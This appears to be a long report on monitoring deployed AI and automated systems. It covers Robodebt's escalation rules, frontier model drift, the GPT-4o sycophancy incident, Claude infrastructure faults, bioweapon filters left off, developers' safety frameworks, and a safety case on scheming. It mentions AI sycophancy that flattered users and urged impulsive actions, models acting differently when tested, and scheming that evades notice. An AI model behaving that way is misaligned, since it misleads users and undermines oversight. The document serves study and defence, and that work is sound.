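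Her theory predicts that staff will explain away a model's first alarm and then treat similar alarms as normal. Staff at Human Services may have come to accept averaging, their "last resort", in this way. They had once used it rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement. By late January 2017 the department had used it to raise debts against 76% of the people in the online scheme, and in later years the share of debts calculated with averaging ranged from about 52% to 66%. A limit on how often staff could use averaging would have exposed the change.

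The theories imply different remedies. Someone has to collect the evidence if it is scattered, or compare current practice with the original limit if standards are slipping. Neither theory requires anyone to lie, so neither fully explains a scheme in which officials intentionally misled others.

One objection to accounts of ignored warnings is that investigators start with a disaster and look backwards. They know which memo was right, while the people who received it also had memos about problems that came to nothing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are seriously wrong, and staff warn about nine of those and about 20% of the 990 sound ones. Only nine of the 207 warnings, about 4%, are then correct, so a manager who ignores them all will usually be right.

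Collecting warnings helps, as the same numbers show. Suppose staff, lawyers and complainants each independently warn about 90% of bad models and 20% of sound ones. All three will warn about roughly seven of the 10 bad models and eight of the 990 sound ones, so a model with all three warnings has nearly an even chance of being bad. Complaints prompted by the same newspaper article should count as one warning.

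The defence that the problem was clear only in hindsight is weaker for Robodebt. The 2014 advice was clear at the time, and officials could have asked the Solicitor-General for a definitive opinion before launch.

### Rules for escalation

An organisation can decide before launch what action each kind of warning requires. The table below is for a hypothetical agency that sends 1,000 debt notices a week and checks 50 of them against employers' records. The stop officer is a named person who has a deputy, written authority to suspend the system, and no savings target to meet.

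| Warning | Who decides | Time limit | Action | If nobody decides in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff or a complainant report that a rule gives wrong results | Model owner | 5 working days | Check 20 cases under that rule | The stop officer takes over |
| At least 5 of 50 checked notices are wrong | Stop officer | 1 working day | Pause the rules involved | All notices stop |
| A lawyer or tribunal finds the method unlawful | Stop officer | 2 working days | Pause, or record reasons to continue; get an outside opinion within 30 days | All notices stop |
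| The owner dismisses three warnings for the same reason within 90 days | Reviewer outside the programme | 10 working days | Examine all three together | The agency's head takes over |
| Someone may have died or come to serious harm because of a notice | Duty officer | 4 hours | Stop notices and collection | All notices and collection stop |

The audit limit is based on the error rate the agency expects. If 2% of notices are normally wrong, a weekly check of 50 will find five or more errors by chance about once in six years. If 20% are wrong, the first check has a 98% chance of reaching that limit. Agreeing on the limit in advance makes it harder for a manager to call the fifth error an exception.

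The outside reviewer needs direct access to cases, advice and complaints, because the Ombudsman's experience shows the risk of relying on the programme for documents. Warnings should also reach decision-makers in their original form, since a summary can omit the important word, as the Robodebt briefing did. For this reason, the Royal Commission recommended attaching relevant legal advice to proposals for Cabinet.

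The log of dismissed warnings should record who dismissed each one, why, and what evidence would change their mind. Institutions can also use it to count how often warnings turn out to be wrong because the system was sound, a figure missing from studies of disasters. The Royal Commission recommended a similar rule for draft legal advice, allowing three months to finalise it or record a decision not to. Under that rule, someone would have had to decide by mid-November 2018 whether to finalise the law firm's August draft, a year before averaging ended. The Australian Government accepted all the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle.

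A stop officer also needs a fallback, or the pressure to restart will be hard to resist. Robodebt sent out about 20,000 letters a week at full scale, while staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year. Manual review could therefore have replaced only about 2% of the work. Most old debts can wait, but an agency that pays benefits would have to decide in advance which payments continue without a check. It should rehearse by switching the software off for a day at least once a year. It should also write down what would permit a restart, so that nobody restarts a system with a legal problem just because its website has improved.

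### The cost of stopping a sound system

A false stop delays work and can remove a protection people need. Let p be the probability that a warning is right, H the harm from running a faulty system while someone investigates, and C the cost of stopping a sound one for the same time. Stopping is better when

p > C/(C + H)

Suppose the investigation takes four weeks and the agency would send 4,000 notices in that time. If the system is faulty, half the notices are wrong and each wrong one does A$500 of harm, so leaving the system running does A$1 million of harm. If the system is sound, stopping it delays all 4,000 notices at a cost of A$50 each, or A$200,000. The agency should therefore stop the system when the probability that it is faulty is above one in six. A single staff warning with a 4% chance of being right justifies a quick check, and three independent warnings justify a stop.

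Stopping a fraud check on payments may let criminals collect money that the agency can't recover. A partial stop often does less harm. The agency can suspend one rule, or keep the software running while staff confirm each decision before it takes effect.

False stops can also make people reluctant to use their authority. With a limit of one in six, as many as five of every six stops could prove unnecessary even if the stop officer judges every warning correctly. The agency's head should accept that figure before the system starts, and judge each stop by what the officer knew at the time.

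## Watching a frontier model that stays in service for years

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at its release. Unlike most of the systems described so far, which did one job for one organisation, it does many jobs for thousands of organisations at once, and its developer usually runs it for them. A public body that builds a service on such a model can't inspect it, and may still need it after the developer stops offering it.

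### What goes out of date around a fixed model

A model's parameters stay the same until its developer trains it again. Much of what the model depends on keeps changing.

A model has no information about events after its training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. If asked how often a US bank should review its models, a model trained before April 2026 will probably give the old guidance's answer of at least once a year. The deployer can prevent this by supplying the new guidance or letting the model search for it.

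A model also has no clock. Unless the deployer states the date in the instructions sent with each question, the model has to infer it and may settle on a date near its cutoff. A model that assumed in 2029 that the year was 2026 would calculate the age of someone born in 1963 as 63 instead of 66, and might tell them they were too young for a pension. The filters around a model can also be out of date. According to a forum commenter quoted in The AI Downside's *‘Responsible AI at Work’* (2026), a copyright filter on Anthropic's Claude models was blocking a poetry book that had entered the US public domain on 1 January 2026. The filter would have been right to block the book through 2025, but users were still complaining about it in September.

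Most deployments connect the model to tools and data that change on their own schedules. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside user, traced a fault in OpenAI's coding tool Codex to a release of 1 October 2025, after which commands started by the tool could run with different settings from the user's. Fitch explains that there were no obvious error messages because the system quietly fell back to another way of working. Fitch reported the cause 99 days after the release.

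A model's users and their reasons for using it also change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if 1% of them took up a new use, that would be five million people.

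Attackers find new methods while the model's defences stay as its developer trained them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it. A new prompting technique or a newly connected tool can therefore enable an attack that nobody could have tested for at launch.

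Finally, users may rely on a model so much that they stop questioning it. When Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, users assumed they were causing the problem, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026). Someone claiming benefits is even less likely to recognise a bad answer than a programmer whose code fails.

### Pinned and updated versions

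A deployer can pin a version, meaning its software always requests the same release of a model. Otherwise, the deployer gets whatever version the developer currently supplies under a general name.

A pinned model version gives more outdated answers as the world changes. Suppose a model answers from memory, and new rules change the correct answer to 2% of questions each quarter. After n quarters, the share of its answers that are out of date is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 8% after one year and 33% after five. Supplying the current rules with each question removes most of this error, as long as someone keeps those rules up to date.

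An updated version has newer knowledge but can change in ways the deployer did not want. In about a year, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT. If a model gets four updates a year, and each has a one in ten chance of making it worse for a particular service, the chance of at least one bad update in five years is 88%.

Pinning fixes the model's parameters but not the computers and software that run it, so a deployer with a pinned version could still get worse answers. According to Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), the faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025 also affected the API, which deployers' software uses to call the model.

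Pinning also merely postpones the change, because developers retire old versions. Anthropic's reports and incident notices mention four successive versions of its Opus model (4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5) in use between February and August 2026. No developer is likely to run every version for five years. If each one stays available for 18 months, a five-year service will have to change models at least three times. An agency that needs three months to test a successor but gets only two months' notice of a retirement has to start testing before the notice arrives. It should ask for the retirement date, or at least the notice period, before signing the contract.

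Most public services do best to pin a version, test its successor on their own questions, and switch on a date they choose. This costs more than accepting updates because two versions have to run side by side for a while, but the deployer has a record of exactly when the model changed.

A deployer can avoid forced retirement by choosing a model with open weights, which are parameters that anyone can download, and running it for as long as it has suitable computers. But the developer can't withdraw a faulty or dangerous version from people who already have a copy. Rao and colleagues report that a participant in one of the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". People can also retrain them for purposes the developer forbids, and another participant said many organisations were not checking whether anyone used retrained models to produce child sexual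 abuse material. A deployer that chooses open weights for their permanence becomes responsible for finding faults, learning of new attacks and deciding when the model is too old.

### Who can see what

The developer can compare traffic from many customers but rarely learns what happened after an answer. It may see that thousands of people asked about housing benefit, but not that a claimant followed the advice and lost money. The deployer can find this out from its own records, but it usually can't tell whether a fault comes from the model, the servers or its own software, or whether other customers have the same problem.

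| | Can see | Usually cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Patterns across customers, server faults, changes to the model | Whether an answer was right for the person who got it |
| Deployer | Complaints, later decisions, its own rules and documents | The model's training, server changes, other customers' complaints |
| User | Their own case and the answer | Whether others got a different answer |

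Sharing all the records is not an option. Rao and colleagues cite work warning that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally pass on without consent, and that privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Neither party's monitoring captures some kinds of use, such as when employees ask an AI service work questions through a personal account.

Developers have begun to publish more of what they see. In September 2026 OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour it observed over six months, along with its scheme for disclosing such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Notices issued during an incident can be much less informative. On 27 October 2026 the first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) named a model and three affected services but did not describe what had gone wrong. A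 deployer could use such a notice to decide when to check its own answers, but not to decide what to look for.

### NIST's survey of monitoring problems

The March 2026 NIST report by Rao and colleagues, AI 800-4, collects the difficulties people have in monitoring AI systems after deployment. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outside specialists and a larger one for members of its AI consortium. About 200 outside experts took part. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and staff did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. The report divides monitoring into six categories, shown here with examples from an imaginary benefits service.

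| Category | What it covers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are answers about the savings limit correct? |
| Operational | Whether service is consistent across the infrastructure | Do all servers give answers of the same quality? |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent and useful to people | Do claimants understand when to ask an officer? |
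| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Can someone extract another claimant's data? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Does it keep records for the required period? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives | Do fewer eligible people apply? |

One gap described in the report is the lack of baselines, which are measurements of normal performance to compare later results with. Participants wanted agreed limits on how far a system could depart from its baseline before someone had to act. Setting a baseline is harder for a frontier model than for a loan model because the frontier model has no single task. A developer's average score across mathematics, coding and conversation is a poor baseline for a benefits service, so the deployer has to build its own.

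Ground truth is also lacking. Rao and colleagues quote a paper that describes correct answers after deployment as often "delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". A question about benefits may have one correct amount but many acceptable explanations, and even experts can disagree about whether an explanation is clear enough. Without baselines and ground truth, drift is hard to detect. "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" one participant asked. Participants were also unsure how often to check, and whether to check on set dates or in response to events.

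The report does not measure how often monitoring fails, and its workshops and literature search ended before the Claude faults of August 2025. Operational monitoring, which covers much of what went wrong in those faults, was among the least discussed categories in both the workshops and the papers.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and by the next day every user had it. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI said it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

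The update's results were generally good in offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI relied on the favourable test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

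OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought these changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

The A/B tests also relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, patterns of use, and users' preferences between answers. If training rewards a model for pleasing people, a test of whether it pleases people can't show that the training went too far. A larger A/B test would only have measured the same preference more precisely. The tests were not an independent check, much like the Post Office's checks on Horizon.

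OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It could act this quickly because it had a sound earlier version and ran every copy of the model itself.

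### Faults in the servers behind Claude

The faults in Claude took about a month to find and fix. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of its requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
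- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code.
- A code change the same day triggered a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. The system sometimes discarded the most probable next word. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault since December 2024, and engineers removed it on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

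Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's server change. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that by then developers were widely sharing examples of bad answers and speculating that the company had quietly changed its models.

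An average score can hide such a fault. Suppose Claude normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, but only 80% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by only 0.08 percentage points. By the sample-size formula used for the sepsis alerts, a tester would need about 870,000 questions to detect that drop reliably. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 1.6 points and the tester would need about 2,300. If the test runs on separate servers, it won't reveal the fault however many questions it includes.

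The average understates how much the affected users noticed, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, and some of them would have had a whole session of bad answers while others had none.

In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the software engineer Mike Hearn criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. Such tests would probably have helped with some faults. They might also have found the compiler fault earlier, but it would still have been hard to catch because it came and went with unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were running.

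### The same pattern in 2026, and the opposite one

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. Six months later, users again noticed problems before the company could reproduce them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints of spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
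| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic had announced the lower default inside the product and knew that it made the model slightly less capable. Many users disliked this trade-off between speed and quality, but the software was working as intended, so no test for faults would have caught it. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by staff all missed the deletion fault. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and many staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. In a broader set of tests run later, the instruction to be brief lowered one score by 3%.

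The API was unaffected this time. A deployer that called the model directly would have avoided the problem, but one that used Anthropic's kit for building agents might not have.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that by the time the company published its explanation on 23 April, some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt that it had denied their experience. A company that can't yet tell whether complaints are more than normal variation can at least say publicly that it is investigating.

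Complaints can also be right when an investigation finds little. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 31 October 2025) reported that OpenAI's Codex team had found no single large fault behind complaints of declining quality. The team blamed a mixture of smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time. The fault that Fitch later traced was already a month old by then and remained in the product. It may have explained only a small part of the complaints, but institutions should keep complaints open even when a search finds no major cause.

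By contrast, a company can notice within minutes when requests to a model fail outright. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models failed, and Anthropic posted its first notice six minutes after the failures began, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). The first notice took 16 minutes on 24 August, according to *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), and seven minutes on 22 September, according to another notice with the same title. Software can count failed requests at once because each one produces an error code, which a bad answer does not.

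### Which signals worked

| Signal | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Claude, August–September 2025 | Claude Code, March–April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Looked good, with none for sycophancy | Missed the faults | Missed the faults at first; a broader set later found one |
| Usage metrics | A/B tests favoured the update | Missed the faults | Not reported |
| Expert or staff impressions | Some testers had doubts before release | Not reported | Staff did not notice the problems at first |
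| User feedback | Helped reveal the problem within days | Led to the discovery | Led to the discovery |
| First change to first remedy for it | 3 days | 30 days | 34 days |

User feedback has the best record in these cases, and expert impressions gave the only warning before release. But tests did better than the table suggests. If a test catches a fault before release, the company has no incident to explain publicly, so a collection of public incidents will mostly contain faults that the tests missed.

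User feedback, like Michigan's appeals, is not a random sample. NIST's workshop participants expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and mainly unhappy users to answer them. People who enjoy flattery won't complain about it, but complaints worked well for Claude Code because programmers soon see whether their code runs.

All these cases began with a change to the system, so the company could look through a record of changes, compare versions and restore an earlier one. When a law changes, the developer's records contain no matching entry, and restoring an earlier version of the model won't help. Tests with fixed answers are even less useful for detecting this kind of change, because their answer keys are out of date too.

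### Methods for a model with many uses

Rerunning a fixed set of questions on a schedule is a good way to detect changes in the model or its servers. The questions should go through the same website and software that the public uses, since a test on a separate server may miss a fault. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, some answers will change for no important reason.

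Comparing results question by question is better than comparing totals. Suppose a model answered 190 of 200 questions correctly at launch and now answers 180 correctly. If 14 answers have turned wrong and four right, the chance of a split this lopsided without a real decline is about 1.5%. If 11 have turned wrong and one right, the total is still 180, but the chance is only 0.3%.

New questions about recent facts and rules test whether the service is up to date. Someone has to write the answers from the new law or official decision, because copying them from the service's own documents would repeat any mistakes there. Some questions should cover the period before the change, because a claimant may need the old rule for last year's payments, and a model that applies the new rule to everything would get those wrong. The test can also include questions about today's date and calculations that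 depend on it.

A deployer can analyse conversations to learn who uses a service and for what, without letting staff read them all. Software can remove names, group conversations by topic and report only topics that at least 50 people raised. This minimum protects privacy but also hides rare uses. If 40 people start asking how to hide savings from the agency, their topic won't appear. Analysis by topic also doesn't reveal intent, which Rao and colleagues cite as a limitation of Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude.

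Human review of a random sample gives the most credible ground truth, but it is slow and takes staff time. As with the sepsis alerts, reviewers should decide the correct answer before they see the model's.

Another model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it may have the same outdated information. Suppose a new rule makes 5% of answers wrong, and the grading model follows the old rule in four out of five of those cases. If it makes no other mistakes, the measured error rate will be 1%. Using another company's model may not help, since both may have learned the old rule from web pages of the same age. The deployer can reduce the problem by giving the grader the current legal text and checking a sample of its grades against human judgements. It needs to repeat that check after every rule change, when earlier measurements of the grader's accuracy are least reliable.

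### A five-year plan for a benefits service

A hypothetical agency uses a frontier model to answer 10,000 questions a week about benefits. The model searches the agency's guidance and explains the rules, while officers still decide every claim. The agency has pinned the model to one version. Before launch, officers checked 600 of its answers and judged 95% correct. This gives the agency the baseline that NIST's participants found missing.

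| When | Check and sample | Owner | What prompts action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly | 200 fixed questions, asked through the public website | Technical lead | Compared with launch, at least 10 more answers have turned wrong than right |
| Weekly | 60 random live answers, judged by benefits officers | Quality lead | 21 or more wrong in a month, or any error that could cost a claimant money |
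| Weekly | All complaints and staff reports, sorted by rule and date | Complaints manager | Three about the same rule |
| Monthly | Topics of all questions, about 43,000 | Data analyst | A new topic reaches 1% of questions |
| Monthly | 100 decided claims, compared with what the model told the claimant | Claims manager | Two contradictions with the same cause |
| Monthly | 50 attempted attacks, including 10 new ones | Security lead | Any new attack succeeds |
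| Monthly | 50 phone interviews about how people used the answers | User researcher | The share who check important answers falls by 15 points between quarters |
| Each rule change | 40 new questions before the rule starts, then 100 live answers in its first week | Benefits policy lead | Any wrong answer about the new rule |
| Each model change | The fixed questions, all current rule questions and 500 recent real ones, on both versions; then a trial with 5% of users for two weeks | Service owner | More errors than the old version, or an officer's unresolved concern |

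The weekly reading produces about 260 judged answers a month. At the baseline error rate, the agency should expect 13 wrong answers a month, and the count would reach the limit of 21 by chance about once in four years. If accuracy fell to 90%, a month's count would reach the limit about 87% of the time. At ten minutes an answer, the reading takes ten hours a week.

Suppose that in an ordinary week about 12 answers to the fixed questions differ from those at launch, because the model's wording and reasoning vary. At least 11 of those 12 would then be wrong by chance about once in six years. A limit this loose misses small declines, which is acceptable because officers also read live answers.

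The 40 questions about a new rule are enough to find frequent mistakes. If the model gets the rule wrong 10% of the time and its mistakes are independent, there is a 98.5% chance of at least one wrong answer. The questions should vary the claimant's circumstances, since 40 versions of one easy case would make the test look stronger than it is.

Any change that could affect the answers counts as a model change, including a new system prompt or search index. A grading model can first compare the two versions' answers to the 500 real questions and pick out the pairs that differ in substance. If 50 pairs differ, officers read those and another 50 that the grader marked as equivalent, without knowing which version wrote which answer. They can delay a release that seems wrong to them even if its scores are good, and the service owner has to record a reason for overruling them. The risk thresholds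 and safety case for the model as a whole need a separate review.

Suppose in the third year the savings limit for one benefit rises from £16,000 to £18,000. The agency updates its guidance, but the search index keeps an old copy. About 3% of questions depend on the limit, so 300 people a week could get a wrong answer.

Most of the routine checks would be slow to expose this. The model still passes the fixed questions, because their answer key also has the old limit. A grading model that reads the same index marks the wrong answers as correct. The officers' weekly sample would contain about two of these wrong answers, mixed with about three ordinary mistakes. A claimant with £17,000 who is told they are ineligible may not apply, so the error won't show up in complaints or decided claims.

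The policy lead writes the rule-change questions from the new regulation and runs them on a test copy of the service with its date set to the day the rule starts, so that an outdated benefit limit is found before it affects anyone. When the copy gives the old limit, the technical lead looks for the cause. If the index is still wrong when the rule starts, the service sends questions about that benefit to officers, and the stop officer can close the whole service if the problem spreads.

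The test questions also go out of date. At twelve rule changes a year, the agency would have 2,400 questions after five years, many about limits that no longer apply. Each question should list the number of the rule it depends on, so that the policy lead can find it and correct or retire it when the rule changes again. The agency should also keep the original answers, because otherwise it can't tell whether a falling score comes from the model or from the revised answer key.

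Throughout the five years, some officers should keep answering a share of the public's questions without the model. This maintains the knowledge they need to judge its answers and lets them take over when it is unavailable. If the agency lays them off once the service looks reliable, as Michigan's agency did with most of its fraud investigators, nobody will be left who can judge the 60 answers a week.

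## Keeping a frontier model's safety assessment current

The benefits agency can check whether its model gives wrong answers about a savings limit, but not easily whether the same model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. The developer tests for such dangers before release, and everyone who uses the model relies on the result. That result can go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

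### What a pre-release assessment assumes

A safety assessment usually combines a finding about what the model can do with a finding about how well its safeguards prevent misuse. Both depend on assumptions that belong in an assumption register:

- The testers drew out the model's real abilities. A model may do much better with a different prompt or more computing time, and it may behave differently if it recognises a test.
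- The safeguards will hold against later attacks as well as the ones the testers knew about.
- The model's tools, memory and users will stay as the assessment describes them.
- The surrounding defences, such as filters, monitoring and the staff who respond to alarms, will keep working.

New tools can overturn a sound conclusion about a model's safety. In a hypothetical test, a model must complete ten steps in a row to break into a practice company network. It succeeds at each step 80% of the time, so it completes the attack in 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of attempts. The developer has decided that a success rate below 50% needs only ordinary safeguards, and it releases the model. Six months later, someone publishes free software that detects a failed step and lets the model retry it once. If the second try is independent of the first, the model, with its parameters unchanged, now succeeds at each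 step 96% of the time and completes the attack in 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, of attempts.

The gain would be smaller if the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Careful testers would also have tested retries, but they can't test every tool that someone will build later. They can leave a margin, for example by treating 11% as too close to the limit.

Wider access has a similar effect. Suppose one harmful request in 100,000 gets past the safeguards. If 50 vetted customers make 20 harmful requests each, there is about a 1% chance that at least one request gets through. If the developer opens the model to 50,000 people who do the same, it should expect ten requests to get through.

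Attacks improve too, so a developer has to keep testing its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that searches for ways past the company's filters for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the system to match the combined findings of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to report such weaknesses. The company judged in October 2026 that it had met this goal, three months early.

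### Filters that were off for eleven months

A safeguard can also stop working without anyone attacking it. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) describes a failure that the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's classifiers, programs that block requests for help with biological weapons, did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talked to its models and gave feedback. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but had not screened many of them adequately.

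A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flagged requests, so reviewers received no alerts. Anthropic later had one of its models read everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of them, deliberate tests of the safeguards for 378, and the remaining 62 came from neither.

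The harm may therefore have been small, but the fault went undetected for eleven months. Testing how well a classifier recognises dangerous requests can't reveal that it isn't receiving any requests. A simple check would probably have exposed the fault in its first week. For every route into the model, it would send a request that the classifier should block and raise an alarm if an answer came back.

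### What three developers promise to do after release

Frontier developers describe their approach to catastrophic risk in documents they call safety frameworks, among other names. Most of the wording below comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which grades twelve of these documents. The table covers the versions in force in late 2025.

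| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it tests again | After a fixed time or a set increase in computing power | When a significant change in deployment means the earlier reports no longer apply | At regular intervals, with an alert level set below the danger level |
| Checks on safeguards | Specifies in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk; reviews performance at a "reasonable cadence" | Outside security audits; outside tests of other safeguards if it thinks them necessary | May update safeguards and safety cases if monitoring shows a need |
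| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a safety group; the board can reverse them | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework |
| What it publishes | Summaries of its evaluations | Factors behind decisions on major deployments | No promise to publish results; aims to tell governments of a material risk to public safety |

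Anthropic mentioned withdrawing a released model as a last resort. OpenAI promised to halt further development if a model reached its highest level of danger, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.

Developers have both loosened and tightened their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had a similar clause, under which it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Under such clauses, a company can weaken its protections because the outside world has changed. Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers.

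Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. The new version dropped the promise not to train more capable models without adequate safeguards, but introduced public Risk Reports on the company's models. Anthropic published one that month and another in August. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists several policy changes since February, including new thresholds for two kinds of danger and new rules on redaction and review. According to Constantin, the company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The August report covered newer models as well, so the higher rating doesn't mean an older model became more dangerous.

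A company's written promises can be a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic dropped its promise about training, but nine months later it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### How the frameworks scored on monitoring

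Stelling and colleagues graded each framework on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and scored firm promises higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three of the four areas and a second scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

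Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Google DeepMind got 20%. A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall doesn't depend on new research. The criteria that matter most after release had some of the lowest scores:

| Criterion | Highest scores | Companies at 10% or below |
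| --- | --- | --- |
| How often to repeat tests of abilities | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | 7 of 12 |
| Allowing for later improvements, such as new tools | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | 7 of 12 |
| Checking that safeguards still work | Anthropic and OpenAI 43% | 6 of 12 |
| Watching outside changes, such as attackers' abilities | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | 10 of 12 |
| Finding new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere 50% | 9 of 12 |
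| Letting outside evaluators report without interference | None above 0% | 12 of 12 |

The fourth row is closest to the problem of a changing world. Most companies promised to track what their models could do, but not whether attackers had become more skilled or whether it had become cheaper to get dangerous work out of a model. In the network example, a company that tracked only its models' abilities would test its next model carefully but might never notice the free software that made the last one dangerous.

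These grades assess only documents, so a company can score badly because its framework is short, even if its habits are good, or score well for detailed promises that it breaks. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the model card that its framework had led people to expect. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but another assessment, which also counted research and other publications, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

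The low scores on monitoring are still informative, because a company that has planned to re-test its released models has little reason to leave the plan out of its policy. But the study graded Anthropic's old policy, so Anthropic's score does not apply to the new one.

### Safety cases as claims with conditions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined setting. A framework states what a company will do for all its models, but a safety case covers one system, so it should also state the conditions under which its argument holds. For example, "This version can't carry out a serious cyberattack with these tools, for these users, against the attack software known in June" is a claim that somebody can check again in December. Without those conditions, the claim that the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack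 is incomplete.

Google DeepMind published one of the most explicit examples in 2025, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need to be able both to act without being noticed and to understand its situation well enough to exploit it. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not good enough at either.

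A team of six outsiders spent about four person-months reviewing this argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, identified three gaps that would make the case hard to keep current:

- **The boundary of the system.** The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The case was for "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
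- **Triggers for a new evaluation.** The case was meant to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months, but this limit was informal and not tied to anything measurable. The reviewers wanted named triggers, such as a model update, a jump in test results, a wider deployment or news of a new threat.
- **Feedback from use.** The case included no process for collecting near misses and odd behaviour and using them to revise the estimate of risk.

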